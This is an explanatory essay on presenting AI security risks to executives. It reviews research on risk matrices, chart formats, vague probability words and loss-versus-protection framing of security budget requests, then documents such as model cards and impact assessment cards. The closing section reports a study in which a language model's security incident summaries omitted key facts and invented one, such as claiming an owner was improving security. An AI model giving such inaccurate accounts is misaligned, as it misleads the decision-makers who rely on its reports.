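Proto and colleagues tested the effect of colour, which those experiments had not done, in two randomised studies published in 2023. Sutherland and Protopopescu summarise the result in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a poster from Cambridge University's Winton Centre. People favoured reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

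This is a problem for companies, because highly numerate people are also the most likely to use a matrix. A finance chief's skill with numbers may be no protection. If the boundary between amber and red on the lender's grid is 10%, cutting an 11% chance to 9% turns a red risk amber, but the defence against extraction saves more than four times as much and changes no colour.

The Winton Centre recommends avoiding colour in a matrix when the aim is to inform rather than to persuade. This implies that colour may help to persuade, and a team could exploit that by drawing a colour boundary just where its own request would cross it. An executive can guard against this by asking who set the boundaries, when they were set, and what the expected loss is before and after the proposed measure.

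*Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, found mixed evidence on whether colour affects decisions about risk, so it would be going too far to say that red itself frightens people into spending. In the best-known line of this research, on whether seeing red before a test makes people do worse, 28 of 50 results showed no effect. The strength of a colour may still matter in some displays. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) follows up a study in which people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map used transparency to show the level of risk. A pale patch on a heat map might similarly look safer than it is.

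### Charts and gambling choices

Charts can also change how much risk people take when real money is involved. Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley (2019), in *Let's Gamble*, first asked 406 online workers to estimate proportions from five kinds of chart. People were most accurate with icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some coloured in), followed by pie charts, bars, triangles and circles. With every chart, they overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones. The overestimation matters for model-level risks, which teams will often present as a small yearly chance.

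In the 2020 version of *Let's Gamble*, 300 people chose between a lottery and a guaranteed payment 25 times, and their choices determined a bonus that averaged about $7. They saw the chance of winning in one of the five charts or only as text. People typically valued a lottery at about 5% more than its average payout with circles and about 2% less with text. Triangles pushed people further towards gambling. With icon arrays, people typically valued a lottery at its average payout.

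That result, which seems to favour icon arrays, came from people gambling to win small prizes. A manager deciding about a defence has to weigh a likely small saving against an unlikely large loss. Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022) tested a choice closer to the manager's in *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, using a computer game. Students could try to defuse a bomb to win 10 points, but it had a 5% to 25% chance of exploding, in which case they usually lost much more. Trying was worthwhile on average in some rounds but not in others.

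Icon arrays did not help the students earn more points than plain percentages did in either the first experiment (88 students) or the second (113). But students took fewer risks when the red icons were scattered across the array instead of grouped at the bottom, especially when the chance of an explosion was higher. A third experiment suggested that this was because scattered icons look more numerous than they are.

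A chart can therefore change a decision without improving it. If the retailer's team shows the chance of refund fraud as scattered red dots, the executives may be more willing to buy the filter but no better at judging whether it is worth $160,000 a year.

Charts that leave out the people who are not harmed have a similar effect. Stone et al. (2003) asked people what they would pay for a safer toothpaste that cut the number of users with gum disease from 30 to 15 out of 5,000. People would pay more when the affected users were shown as stick figures than when they were given as numbers. Asterisks and bars had much the same effect, so it didn't depend on a human shape. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2019) also report that graphs showing only the people affected tend to increase perceived risk and the wish to avoid it. A fair slide about a 5% yearly chance would show the 95 uneventful years out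 of 100 as well as the five bad ones.

The way a team writes a fraction can affect decisions. In experiments by Pighin et al. (2023), people were less willing to gamble when the chance of a loss was written as, say, "1 in 20" rather than "5 in 100". The effect persisted when gambling was the better choice on average, but disappeared when the difference between the options grew. Presentation may therefore matter most in close decisions, such as the one about the retailer's filter. The daily limit on refunds is so worthwhile that the format probably matters little.

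The chart executives prefer may not be the one they understand best. Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023), in *The Lure of Beauty*, gave 160 people information about the benefits and side effects of painkillers, and found that they chose a format largely because it was attractive, not because they understood it better. Similarly, more of Sutherland and colleagues' participants preferred the labels from 1 to 5 (42%) than the labels that worked better (35%). A CISO could learn more by showing a draft to one colleague from outside the security team and asking which of two risks is larger, and by how much, than by asking executives which chart they prefer.

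### What does "likely" mean?

Many reports avoid numbers and say that an attack is "likely" or "possible". People interpret these words very differently, though they sound suitably cautious when nobody has measured the chance. Sutherland and colleagues give the example of intelligence analysts, who have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

If the lender's CISO warns of a "serious possibility" of a $4 million leak, one director might therefore assume an expected loss of $800,000 and another $3.2 million. The CISO may have had the 5% estimate in mind, which gives $200,000. All three could agree with the warning without noticing that they disagree about the risk.

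Defining probability words in a key may not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu and colleagues showing that people's interpretations can vary hugely even when they have specific guidelines on what the words mean. A key deep in a board paper is also easy to ignore. Putting the figures in the sentence itself is probably safer, for example, "we think the chance is between 2% and 10% a year, and this is mostly a guess."

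The same vagueness affects the people who fill in a matrix. Krisper asks how a "very low chance" differs from a "remote chance", and where the border lies between once a week and once a month. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and found that assessors could rate the same hazard very differently, even after lengthy reflection. They trace the differences partly to worldviews and beliefs, which a clearer definition of "likely" would not change. A machine learning engineer who doubts that attackers care about the model and a security analyst who expects attacks everywhere could put the same risk at opposite ends of the grid.

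Numbers, on the other hand, can look more precise than they are. Sutherland and colleagues accept that labels such as 125 and 625 could have this effect, but they think the "wiggle room" in vague language is a much greater ethical risk. Their view is persuasive where money is at stake, because a director can challenge a figure of 10% far more easily than the word "possible".

### The case for keeping the matrix

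Risk matrices are still used after nearly two decades of Cox's criticism, and their defenders have practical reasons. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, produces timely results, and prompts a robust discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. An international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and rapid ranking as the strengths of matrices. A security team could place 40 risks on a grid in an afternoon, but carefully simulating the losses from each one would take much longer.

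Poor data is a better reason for using a coloured grid than critics tend to acknowledge. If a team knows the yearly chance of extraction only to within a factor of ten, a cell that runs from 1% to 10% describes that knowledge fairly, whereas a figure of 4.7% would be too precise. But choosing the right cell takes the same judgement as writing down a range, and a range doesn't have to follow the grid's boundaries.

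Talbot also claims that matrices give some consistency in ranking risks, but the evidence is against this. Ball and Watt found widely scattered ratings, and the international standard itself warns of significant variation between raters. The popularity of matrices is not strong evidence that they work either. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, although national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them.

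Krisper wants companies to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, and works on a tool of that kind. The theoretical arguments for doing so are strong, but they don't show that a board would choose better with a loss curve than with a grid. None of the experiments on matrices compared the two formats using directors as participants.

Vatanpour and colleagues take a sensible middle position, which is to use a matrix to start a discussion but never to make the decision. The lender's CISO could use one to choose which five of 40 risks to cover in the board's 15 minutes, after checking that no rare but ruinous risk has ended up in a green cell. For the request to spend $80,000 on the credit model, the CISO should replace the matrix with the estimated chance of a leak, given as a range, the cost of a leak, how much of the risk the training method would remove, and the cost of business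 lost to less accurate scores.

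## Does it matter whether a request speaks of losses or of protection?

Once the lender's CISO has an estimate and a way to display it, the CISO still has to word the request. The training method would cut the expected annual loss from a leak of customer data from $200,000 to $100,000. The CISO can say that it protects $100,000 a year, or that the company will lose another $100,000 a year without it. Describing the same outcomes in different words is called framing.

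Security teams usually talk about losses, often in frightening terms, a habit nicknamed "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Some researchers think it backfires. The experiments on this question concern ordinary cybersecurity, money or health, and none involved an attack on an AI model.

### The disease problem

Research on framing goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Half of the participants read about lives saved and half about deaths:

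| | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both rows describe the same programmes. Yet most people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

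The effect has replicated well, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an analysis of more than 40 similar studies in which 63% of participants chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 41% in the "die" version.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, rather than by the situation they end up in. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

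People also become less sensitive as the numbers grow, so saving 600 lives doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200. In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. By this formula, saving 600 lives is worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only about 88% as much as saving 200 for certain, and people take the certain option. With deaths, the same curve makes a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feel about 95% as bad as losing 400 for certain, so people choose the gamble.

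The 2.25 in the formula represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It does not affect the choice between the two programmes described in deaths, because it multiplies both equally.

This detail matters because the same theory can support opposite advice about security budgets. Loss aversion suggests that a warning about losses will move managers more than a promise of protection, but the disease problem suggests that managers who are thinking about losses will gamble, and so perhaps leave the risk alone.

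Small probabilities complicate this further. By the curve alone, a 5% chance of losing $4 million should feel only about 70% as bad as a certain loss of $200,000, so the lender would prefer to take the risk. But under prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, which makes the risk feel worse and helps to explain why people buy insurance. Model-level risks often have a small yearly probability, whereas the disease problem uses probabilities of one third and two thirds.

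### A security version

Beebe, Young and Chang (2014), in *Framing Information Security Budget Requests to Influence Investment Decisions*, rewrote the disease problem for people who had set or influenced an organisation's security budget. Participants imagined a company that was allocating money to information security and would otherwise expect to lose $600,000 in assets. They chose one of two security programmes:

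| | Programme A | Programme B | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets saved (20 people) | $200,000 saved with certainty | 1/3 chance that $600,000 is saved, 2/3 chance that nothing is | 70% |
| Assets lost (24 people) | $400,000 lost with certainty | 1/3 chance that nothing is lost, 2/3 chance that $600,000 is | 17% |

That is 14 of 20 people, compared with 4 of 24. The groups are small, but a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

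Of about 600 people invited, 51 responded and 44 gave usable answers. Feedback before the survey suggested that some people disliked how simple the scenario was. The 31 who described themselves had an average of 18 years' experience in information security, so many participants were probably more like the people who write budget requests than the finance chief who turns them down.

Beebe and colleagues conclude that scaring top management may achieve the opposite of what the security team wants. They reason that people who read about losses took more risk, and people willing to take more risk "will presumably invest less in information security". They suggest that requests should describe what the company will protect.

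### Would talk of losses shrink the budget?

The experiment can't show that the wording affects budgets, because participants couldn't refuse to invest. They chose between two security programmes, neither of which had a price. The wording changed their preference for certainty, and the link from that preference to a smaller budget is a guess, as the word "presumably" indicates.

The result is more relevant to a company choosing between two kinds of protection. The online retailer could limit the total refunds its assistant issues in a day, which reliably caps the damage, or buy a filter that stops some attacks completely and misses others. The executives may prefer the limit if the security team talks about money saved, and the filter if the team talks about money lost. Neither choice would show how much they want to spend.

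The conclusion about budgets depends on managers seeing the price of protection as a certain loss and the attack as a gamble. That is plausible, but they may not see the price that way. Beebe and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which people chose between a small chance of a very large loss and a certain smaller payment. People accepted the payment much more often when the researchers called it an insurance premium rather than a loss.

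It is also unclear how participants understood the options. "$200,000 worth of assets will be saved" does not specify what happens to the other $400,000. Someone could reasonably read it as at least $200,000 saved, and read the other version as at least $400,000 lost. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to prefer it only in the first.

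DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much such omissions matter. DeKay gave 1,697 US adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and a financial investment. With the usual incomplete descriptions, which Beebe and colleagues also used, 23.8% chose the risky option when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. When both options were described with their good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap fell from about 24 percentage points to 10, so a good part of the usual effect depends on what the description leaves out.

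### Executives who could say no

Menon and Siponen (2020), in *Executives' Commitment to Information Security*, came closer to a real budget request. In 2012 they wrote to executives at 690 of the largest companies in Finland, and 132 replied. More than half were presidents, chairs or chief executives, and none was a security officer.

Each executive read five short proposals, which gave the risk of a breach (low, medium or high), the loss it would cause (also low, medium or high) and the cost of the solution as a percentage of that loss. Each proposal ended with a statement that investing would make the company less vulnerable or that not investing would make it more vulnerable. Executives then rated how likely they were to commit to the request, from 1 to 7, so they could reject it. Excluding a few unclear answers, there were 655 responses.

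On average, the wording made no difference. The contents of the proposal made a lot:

| What varied in the proposal | Average support |
|---|---|
| Risk of a breach: low / high | 4.23 / 5.36 |
| Loss from a breach: low / high | 4.30 / 5.35 |
| Cost of the solution: 15% / 95% of the loss | 5.56 / 4.24 |
| Wording: investing helps / not investing harms | 4.86 / 4.83 |

For anyone writing a request, this table is probably the most useful result in the research on framing security budgets. A team would do better to spend its time finding a cheaper defence than choosing between "protect" and "lose".

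Menon and Siponen also checked whether the average hid effects that cancel out. Executives became less willing to commit as the cost rose, especially when the proposal warned against not investing. For each extra ten percentage points of cost, support fell by about 0.20 points with the positive wording and 0.27 with the warning. Since the averages were equal, this implies that the warning did slightly better for cheap solutions and slightly worse for expensive ones. They found no such pattern for the size of the risk or of the loss.

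They also asked executives how they like subordinates to persuade them. Some preferred facts and evidence of a return on investment, while others wanted an exciting idea or an inspiring vision. A preference for facts didn't change the effect of the wording. Executives who liked to be inspired responded somewhat *better* to the warning, by 0.17 points of commitment for each extra point on the scale for this preference.

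The results table is a better guide here than the paper's discussion, which gives the opposite advice, to avoid warnings with such executives because they are so sensitive to cost. The discussion compares the gain of 0.17 with the fall of 0.27 for a ten-point increase in cost, but 0.20 of that fall happens with either wording. The warning accounts for only the other 0.07, which is less than the gain. The analysis also did not test whether executives who like inspiration care more about cost than others do.

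The evidence for both interactions is fairly weak. Each estimate is only about twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and the researchers tested five interactions in all. Kühberger also finds no consistent link across studies between people's thinking style and how strongly framing affects them. So it would be unwise for a CISO to tailor a request to a finance chief they judge to be "inspirational".

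### When security professionals name a price

Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues studied spending more directly in *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*. In early 2016, they asked 78 students and graduates of a master's programme in information security, most of whom worked in the field, what they would pay.

One group had $30 and faced a 5%, 15% or 50% chance of losing $10. Another group had nothing and faced the matching chance of winning $10, so a 5% chance of losing became a 95% chance of winning. Participants said how much they would pay to improve the odds, make the bad outcome less severe, or eliminate the risk.

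The gain wording made people willing to pay more only when the payment would eliminate the risk. When it would reduce the risk, the groups did not differ significantly. Most defences against attacks on models, including the lender's training method and the retailer's filter, only reduce the risk, so the finding of no significant difference is more relevant.

Even the difference in what people would pay to remove a risk may not be due to gains and losses. The first group, who faced a loss, said what they would pay "to avoid playing the lottery completely". The second group said what they would pay to avoid the risk "and gain $10 for sure", wording that included an attractive sum. A third group also faced losses, but received $10 before each gamble instead of $30 at the start. Their question included the words "the risk of losing $10", and they too offered more than the first group. Mersinas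 and colleagues suggest that giving a security team money project by project might make it more cautious. But the third group might have offered more because their question included the $10.

Another part of the experiment is awkward for the idea that talk of losses discourages spending. All participants imagined protecting an asset worth $75,000 and said what they would pay to remove the risk to it entirely:

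| Chance of losing the asset | Expected loss | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,750 | about $12,100 |
| 15% | $11,250 | about $16,100 |
| 50% | $37,500 | about $25,700 |

The question was about losses throughout, and at a 5% chance the professionals offered more than three times the expected loss. They offered less than the expected loss only when the chance was 50%. Prospect theory predicts this pattern for small and large probabilities. A security specialist who thinks in terms of losses may therefore want to spend too much on a rare model-level risk. However, the offers were hypothetical, and a finance chief might be less generous.

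### Students and shoppers

*Investing in Prevention or Paying for Recovery* (Cartwright, Cartwright and Xue, 2019) used a game with small, real payments. In each of 20 rounds, 77 students at the University of Kent solved a puzzle to earn a computer file worth 100 tokens. They could then spend up to 50 tokens to prevent a cyber attack. Someone who spent nothing had a 50% chance of an attack, and someone who spent all 50 had none. They could also commit up to 50 tokens to recovering the file after an attack, and each token bought a 1% chance of success.

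Every level of spending in the game gave the same average payoff, so players were choosing only how much risk to take. This should have made it easy for framing to have an effect. Some instructions described recovering the file as a gain (the player would "regain the 100 Tokens"), and others described failing to recover it as a loss ("the 100 Tokens are lost"). Cartwright and colleagues expected the gain wording to encourage prevention and the loss wording to encourage gambling on recovery.

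| Average tokens spent | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| Recovery | 22.7 | 26.0 |

Both differences were in the expected direction, but the one for prevention was tiny and the one for recovery was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that their wording may have been too subtle, or that framing may be hard to manipulate in cybersecurity. Differences between players were much larger, with almost a quarter spending the maximum on prevention and 13% spending nothing.

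A loss warning did help in an experiment on careful behaviour, reported in *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020). In the experiment, 120 internet users in Spain bought a desktop wallpaper in a simulated online shop. Half saw a message saying they could win the maximum payment if they navigated safely. The other half read that they could lose part of it if they didn't. Five habits, such as choosing a strong password and logging out, determined each participant's chance of suffering a simulated attack, which could range from 5% to 65%.

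This chance averaged 33.2% among people who saw the gain message and 28.4% among those who saw the loss message. No single habit differed significantly between the groups, though 35% logged out after the loss message and 20% after the gain message. The comparison comes from a larger study that tested several other warnings on 600 people, which makes a lucky result somewhat more likely. However, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosoff and others that had a similar result. Its participants advised an imaginary friend on a security problem, and gave safer advice the more the scenario emphasized losses.

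Staff who defend networks may respond to framing too, but the evidence is thin. Bos, Paul and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Gain/Loss Framing in Cyber Defense Decision-Making*, gave 17 experienced professionals realistic scenarios and found a framing effect in one of two main problems. Defenders whose network started in quarantine used quarantine more than those who had to begin it themselves. They may simply have been reluctant to change the existing settings, and the researchers discuss other explanations.

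### Why the results conflict

These experiments look contradictory mainly because they measured different decisions:

| Study | Participants | What they decided | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beebe and colleagues | 44 people with influence on security budgets | Which of two programmes to choose, with no price | Large |
| Menon and Siponen | 132 senior executives | Whether to commit to a priced proposal | None on average |
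| Mersinas and colleagues | 78 people, mostly security professionals | How much to pay | Only for removing a risk completely |
| Cartwright and colleagues | 77 students | How much to spend in a game of chance | Little |
| Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues | 120 online shoppers | How carefully to behave | Small, in favour of the loss warning |

Kühberger distinguishes two kinds of framing that people often treat as one. In risky-choice framing, people choose between a certain and a risky option, as in the disease problem. This has a solid effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. In goal framing, also called message framing, a message describes either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it. Analyses that pool many such studies find effects of about 0.1 standard deviations or less, often indistinguishable from zero. In one set of studies on environmentally friendly shopping,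 the positive message worked better in 12 and the negative one in ten.

Most budget requests say what will happen if the company buys the defence or doesn't. The Finnish proposals and the Spanish warnings also described the consequences of acting or not acting, whereas Beebe and colleagues tested a risky choice. The closest evidence therefore suggests that switching from "lose" to "protect" will have little effect, and that nobody can say with confidence in which direction.

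The participants also differed, since a chief executive has to weigh security against the company's other possible purchases, while a shopper only has to remember to log out. The difference in tasks probably explains more of the conflict, though, because traits such as personality and skill with numbers seem to make little difference to framing, according to Kühberger's review. Nobody has settled which matters more by giving executives, security staff and students the same problem.

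### Fear is more than a frame

A loss frame differs from a fear appeal, although critics of "fear, uncertainty and doubt" tend to treat them as one. "Without the filter, we expect to lose another $120,000 a year" is a loss frame, and it describes the same fact as "the filter protects $120,000 a year". A slide that shows only the $3.5 million worst case and a newspaper headline about a ruined competitor is a fear appeal, and it gives the executives different information. None of the five experiments in the table tested anything like that slide, so a CISO can't learn from them whether fear works.

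There is still a practical reason to be careful with it. Beebe and colleagues say that, in their experience, many senior executives have come to doubt security teams' figures for the chance and impact of an attack, though they did not test this. If they are right, a team that exaggerates may get its money this year and find next year that nobody believes its estimate. The problem would be worse for model-level risks, where estimates are weak and rest largely on the team's credibility.

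### When does a frame mislead?

Every request has to be worded in some way, so framing is not always dishonest. A useful test is whether the wording gives the decision-maker a reason.

Kühberger distinguishes logically equivalent descriptions from ones that emphasise different sides of the same thing. "The filter stops 60% of incidents" and "the filter lets 40% through" are equivalent, so if the finance chief approves the first and rejects the second, nothing about the filter can justify the different decisions. By contrast, the lender's CISO can describe extraction as a way for clients to obtain customers' personal data, or as a way for a competitor to copy an expensive model. Both are true, and each gives the executives a separate reason to care. An executive who had not known about the second risk may sensibly change their mind on hearing of it.

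Emphasis can also mislead when it leaves out a fact that would have changed the decision. Suppose the retailer's team says that its filter would protect $120,000 a year, or warns that the company will lose $120,000 more a year without it. Both statements are correct if the yearly chance of an incident is 10%. But both leave out the filter's cost, which is $160,000 a year once the lost business is included, so an executive who approves the filter after hearing either one has been misled.

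The word "premium" raises a similar problem because it implies insurance, which pays out after a loss. A filter that fails to stop a prompt injection doesn't compensate the company, so calling it "insurance against prompt injection" would be misleading. A team may still be tempted to use the phrase if people accept a payment more readily when it is called insurance.

Menon and Siponen think that negative wording makes executives examine a proposal more carefully, including its cost. They conclude that when a message is difficult, such as a high cost, it may be more effective to avoid approaches that trigger careful thought. This prediction rests on their shaky result about cost. Following the advice would also mean keeping executives from looking closely at the most expensive requests, which most need scrutiny. A security team that did this would be working against the managers it is supposed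 to inform.

Persuasive framing helps the company only if the security request deserves the money. Beebe and colleagues acknowledge that the largest security budget may not be the best one for the company. The retailer's filter may cost more than it saves, and a frame that gets it approved would then help the company waste money. Persuasion is easier to defend when the security request is the better project, because a neutral security team may lose the money to a sales team that presents its own project in the best light.

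### Giving both sides

The obvious remedy is to describe each option in both ways. Kühberger reports an experiment by Druckman in which the certain option in the disease problem read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. In DeKay's much larger experiment, complete descriptions cut the effect by more than half but did not remove it, which suggests that Druckman's result does not hold in general.

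Giving both sides may work much like giving only the positive one. In a study of medical choices, *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, with or without death rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only death rates. A review of research with cancer patients, *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, includes a similar case, in which only the purely negative description made a more effective but more toxic treatment less attractive. These were health decisions, and none of the five security experiments tried a request that gave both sides, although Beebe and colleagues propose testing one.

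Even so, a complete description has an advantage that doesn't depend on psychology, because it makes an omission harder to hide. The retailer's team could write:

> Without the filter, we expect to lose about $200,000 a year on average. With it, we expect to lose about $80,000 and to spend $160,000. This assumes a 10% yearly chance of an incident, which is mostly a guess.

Anyone can add $80,000 and $160,000 and see that the filter costs more than it saves at that probability. If the team believes the probability is higher, the discussion can turn to which estimate is more believable.

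Executives can do this themselves without waiting for the team. A finance chief who receives a request that describes losses can rewrite it to describe what the company would keep, add the price, and check whether they would still make the same decision.

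## Do documents written for non-specialists help?

A finance chief can rework a request only if someone has written down the relevant facts. Developers and companies produce several kinds of document about AI systems, some of which managers could read without training in machine learning. Researchers have tested a few of these documents on developers, compliance staff, security analysts and the public, but not on managers deciding whether to pay for protection.

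### Documents that already exist

| Document | Main readers | What a manager can learn | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers who use the model | Intended use, measured performance, some known limits | How the manager's own company uses the model |
| System card | Companies adopting the system | Risks of putting the system into use | Security controls around the model |
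| Impact assessment report | Regulators, experts, people affected | Who could be harmed, and the planned protections | The company's likely loss and the price of each protection |
| Executive summary | Managers and directors | The consequence and the decision needed | The evidence needed to check it |

Developers introduced model cards to state a model's intended use, its performance across groups of people and its known limitations, as *Knowledge Cards* (2026) recounts. Puhlfürß (2025) points out in *Model Cards Revisited* that the readers are often developers too. A card can still be useful to a manager. For example, if a lender bought a credit model whose card lists small personal loans as the intended use, an executive can ask why the company uses it for mortgages.

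However, a model card may lack the information a manager most needs. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of many model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Even a complete card may not help much. Everyone interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that an analyst without expertise would understand a model card or know how to act on it. They also found the standard card too long to skim, and most complained about jargon.

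System cards should cover more than the model, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most focus on it and omit controls such as access rules, logging and limits on the number of requests. These controls matter a great deal to the online retailer. A supplier might accurately report that its language model resists most prompt injections, but the supplier doesn't know that the retailer lets its refund assistant pay out any amount without human approval.

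An impact assessment report describes what a system is for, whom it could benefit or harm, and how its owner plans to reduce the harm. The law requires some companies to write one. These reports address a manager's concerns more directly than a model card does, but they are long, often technical, and mostly about harm to people outside the company. A lender's finance chief could read forty pages on customers' privacy without learning what a leak would cost the company.

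### The Impact Assessment Card

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tried to condense such a report into one page that people without technical training could use. They first collected 14 design ideas from earlier research, such as icons, traffic lights and food labels. They then held three focus groups with 12 people in total: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four others. Each participant sketched a card for an imaginary system that finds crime hotspots from security camera footage.

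The groups wanted the card to cover the system's data, models, benefits, risks and protections, and whom to contact about problems. They also wanted plain language, a format that people with disabilities could use, and a design that worked across cultures. The researchers revised the card several times. The version they tested lists each risk beside the protections against it and shows who is affected. A box in the corner gives the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act, and a code links to the full report.

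For the main test, the researchers recruited 235 people in the US through the online platform Prolific. Each person used the card for one imaginary system and a full report for the other. One system recognised supermarket customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read licence plates in the car park. The researchers wrote the reports themselves, covering the same content as the cards in more detail.

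After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts addressed theirs to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the company using the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Participants | Email rating: report / card | Average time: report / card | Preferred the card |
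|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 / 3.53 | 7 min 40 s / 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 / 3.59 | 9 min 55 s / 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 / 2.92 | 6 min 34 s / 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card improved ratings substantially, and it helped specialists as much as everyone else. People's self-rated expertise made no significant difference to the quality of their emails. A short document can therefore be useful to specialists as well, and a CISO might well prefer one.

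The study did not test comprehension directly, for example by asking participants what the system did or how likely it was to fail. A good email suggests that its writer understood something, but a person can copy a risk and its protection from the card without understanding either. The raters also gave credit for mentioning risks and protections, which the card lists side by side. This may explain some of the card's advantage, because compliance experts' ratings rose by more than a point with the card, but they made only slightly more arguments (3.26 on average, against 2.95).

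Participants recommended or opposed an imaginary system, with no budget and nothing at stake for their own company, so none of them was making a funding decision. Bogucka and colleagues hope to include organisational leaders in later work. The card also has no space for the cost and drawbacks of a protection, so the lender's executives could learn from it that customer data might leak, but not that preventing this would cost $80,000 a year and reduce accuracy somewhat.

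The risk level in the corner could mislead them as well. Under the AI Act, "high risk" is a legal category that depends on what a system is used for. The face recognition checkout is high risk because it identifies people by their physical features. A director used to a risk matrix could easily take the label to mean an incident is likely.

Some participants thought the card left out too much. One developer found it a little simple and suspected something was missing from the big picture. The researchers don't want the card to replace the full report. A company could reasonably give executives the card and keep the report for whoever has to check it.

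### A separate explanation for each reader

One page may not suit everyone, since a finance chief and a head of customer service worry about different things. A company could ask a language model to write a separate explanation for each. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues explored a similar approach in *Who Sees the Risk?* (November 2025) for AI used in medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and fraud detection.

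A language model first listed the people involved in each use, such as surgeons, patients and nurses. The researchers reworded each description in six ways. A risk assessment tool that also uses language models then identified the risks for each person. The researchers kept a risk only if it appeared for every rewording that produced any risks. Another tool then wrote rules explaining why a risk did or did not matter to someone in that role.

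The study counted a conflict whenever at least two roles disagreed on whether something was a risk. Conflicts arose over 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in self-driving vehicles and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis.

These numbers show that a language model's list of risks changes with the role in the prompt. No surgeon or patient took part, so the study didn't test whether real ones disagree. The method may also create some of the conflicts. If the model omits a risk in one of six rewordings for nurses, the method drops that risk from the nurses' list and records a conflict between nurses and everyone else.

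The researchers also proposed an interactive map of these conflicts and suggested that such explanations could support AI governance. They did not test whether anyone understood the explanations, found the map useful or made a better decision with it. They acknowledged that invented stakeholders may not behave like real ones.

The lender's CISO could still use a language model to guess what the finance chief will ask, and then check the guesses with the finance chief. Sending every executive a different explanation is riskier. If the finance chief reads about a $4 million loss and the head of lending reads only about lower accuracy, they may argue without realising they have different facts. The figures should be the same in every version, even if the emphasis changes.

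### Letting AI write the board summary

IANS Research's *Using AI to Turn Security Metrics into Board-Ready Insights* (2026) advises security leaders to use language models to translate jargon, tailor summaries to the finance chief or the board, and highlight the business implications. It sensibly recommends keeping the technical detail available beneath the summaries, but it reports no test of the approach and doesn't warn that the model may make mistakes.

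The main danger is a summary that reads well but leaves out the uncertainty or introduces an error. A director can't spot a missing "possibly" the way they can spot jargon. No published study seems to have tested AI-written summaries of model-level risks on real boards. The closest one concerns ordinary security incidents at Google.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, summarise the records of 50 real security incidents. Such summaries inform affected stakeholders, auditors and lawyers. The researchers prompted the model to avoid technical words, stick to facts and make no assumptions. Security analysts then compared its summaries with those their colleagues had originally written.

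The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They said the AI summary omitted important details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. One summary omitted the fact that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key, which a manager would want to know. Another stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, although the record contained no such information. An executive who read this might decide that no more money was needed.

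The results were much better when people edited the AI's drafts. Two other analysts preferred the edited version to the original human summary in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), and the original in 17. The originals may have been weaker because their authors wrote them during a working day, whereas the editors were taking part in an experiment. The editing was essential because 59% of the AI drafts needed factual correction.

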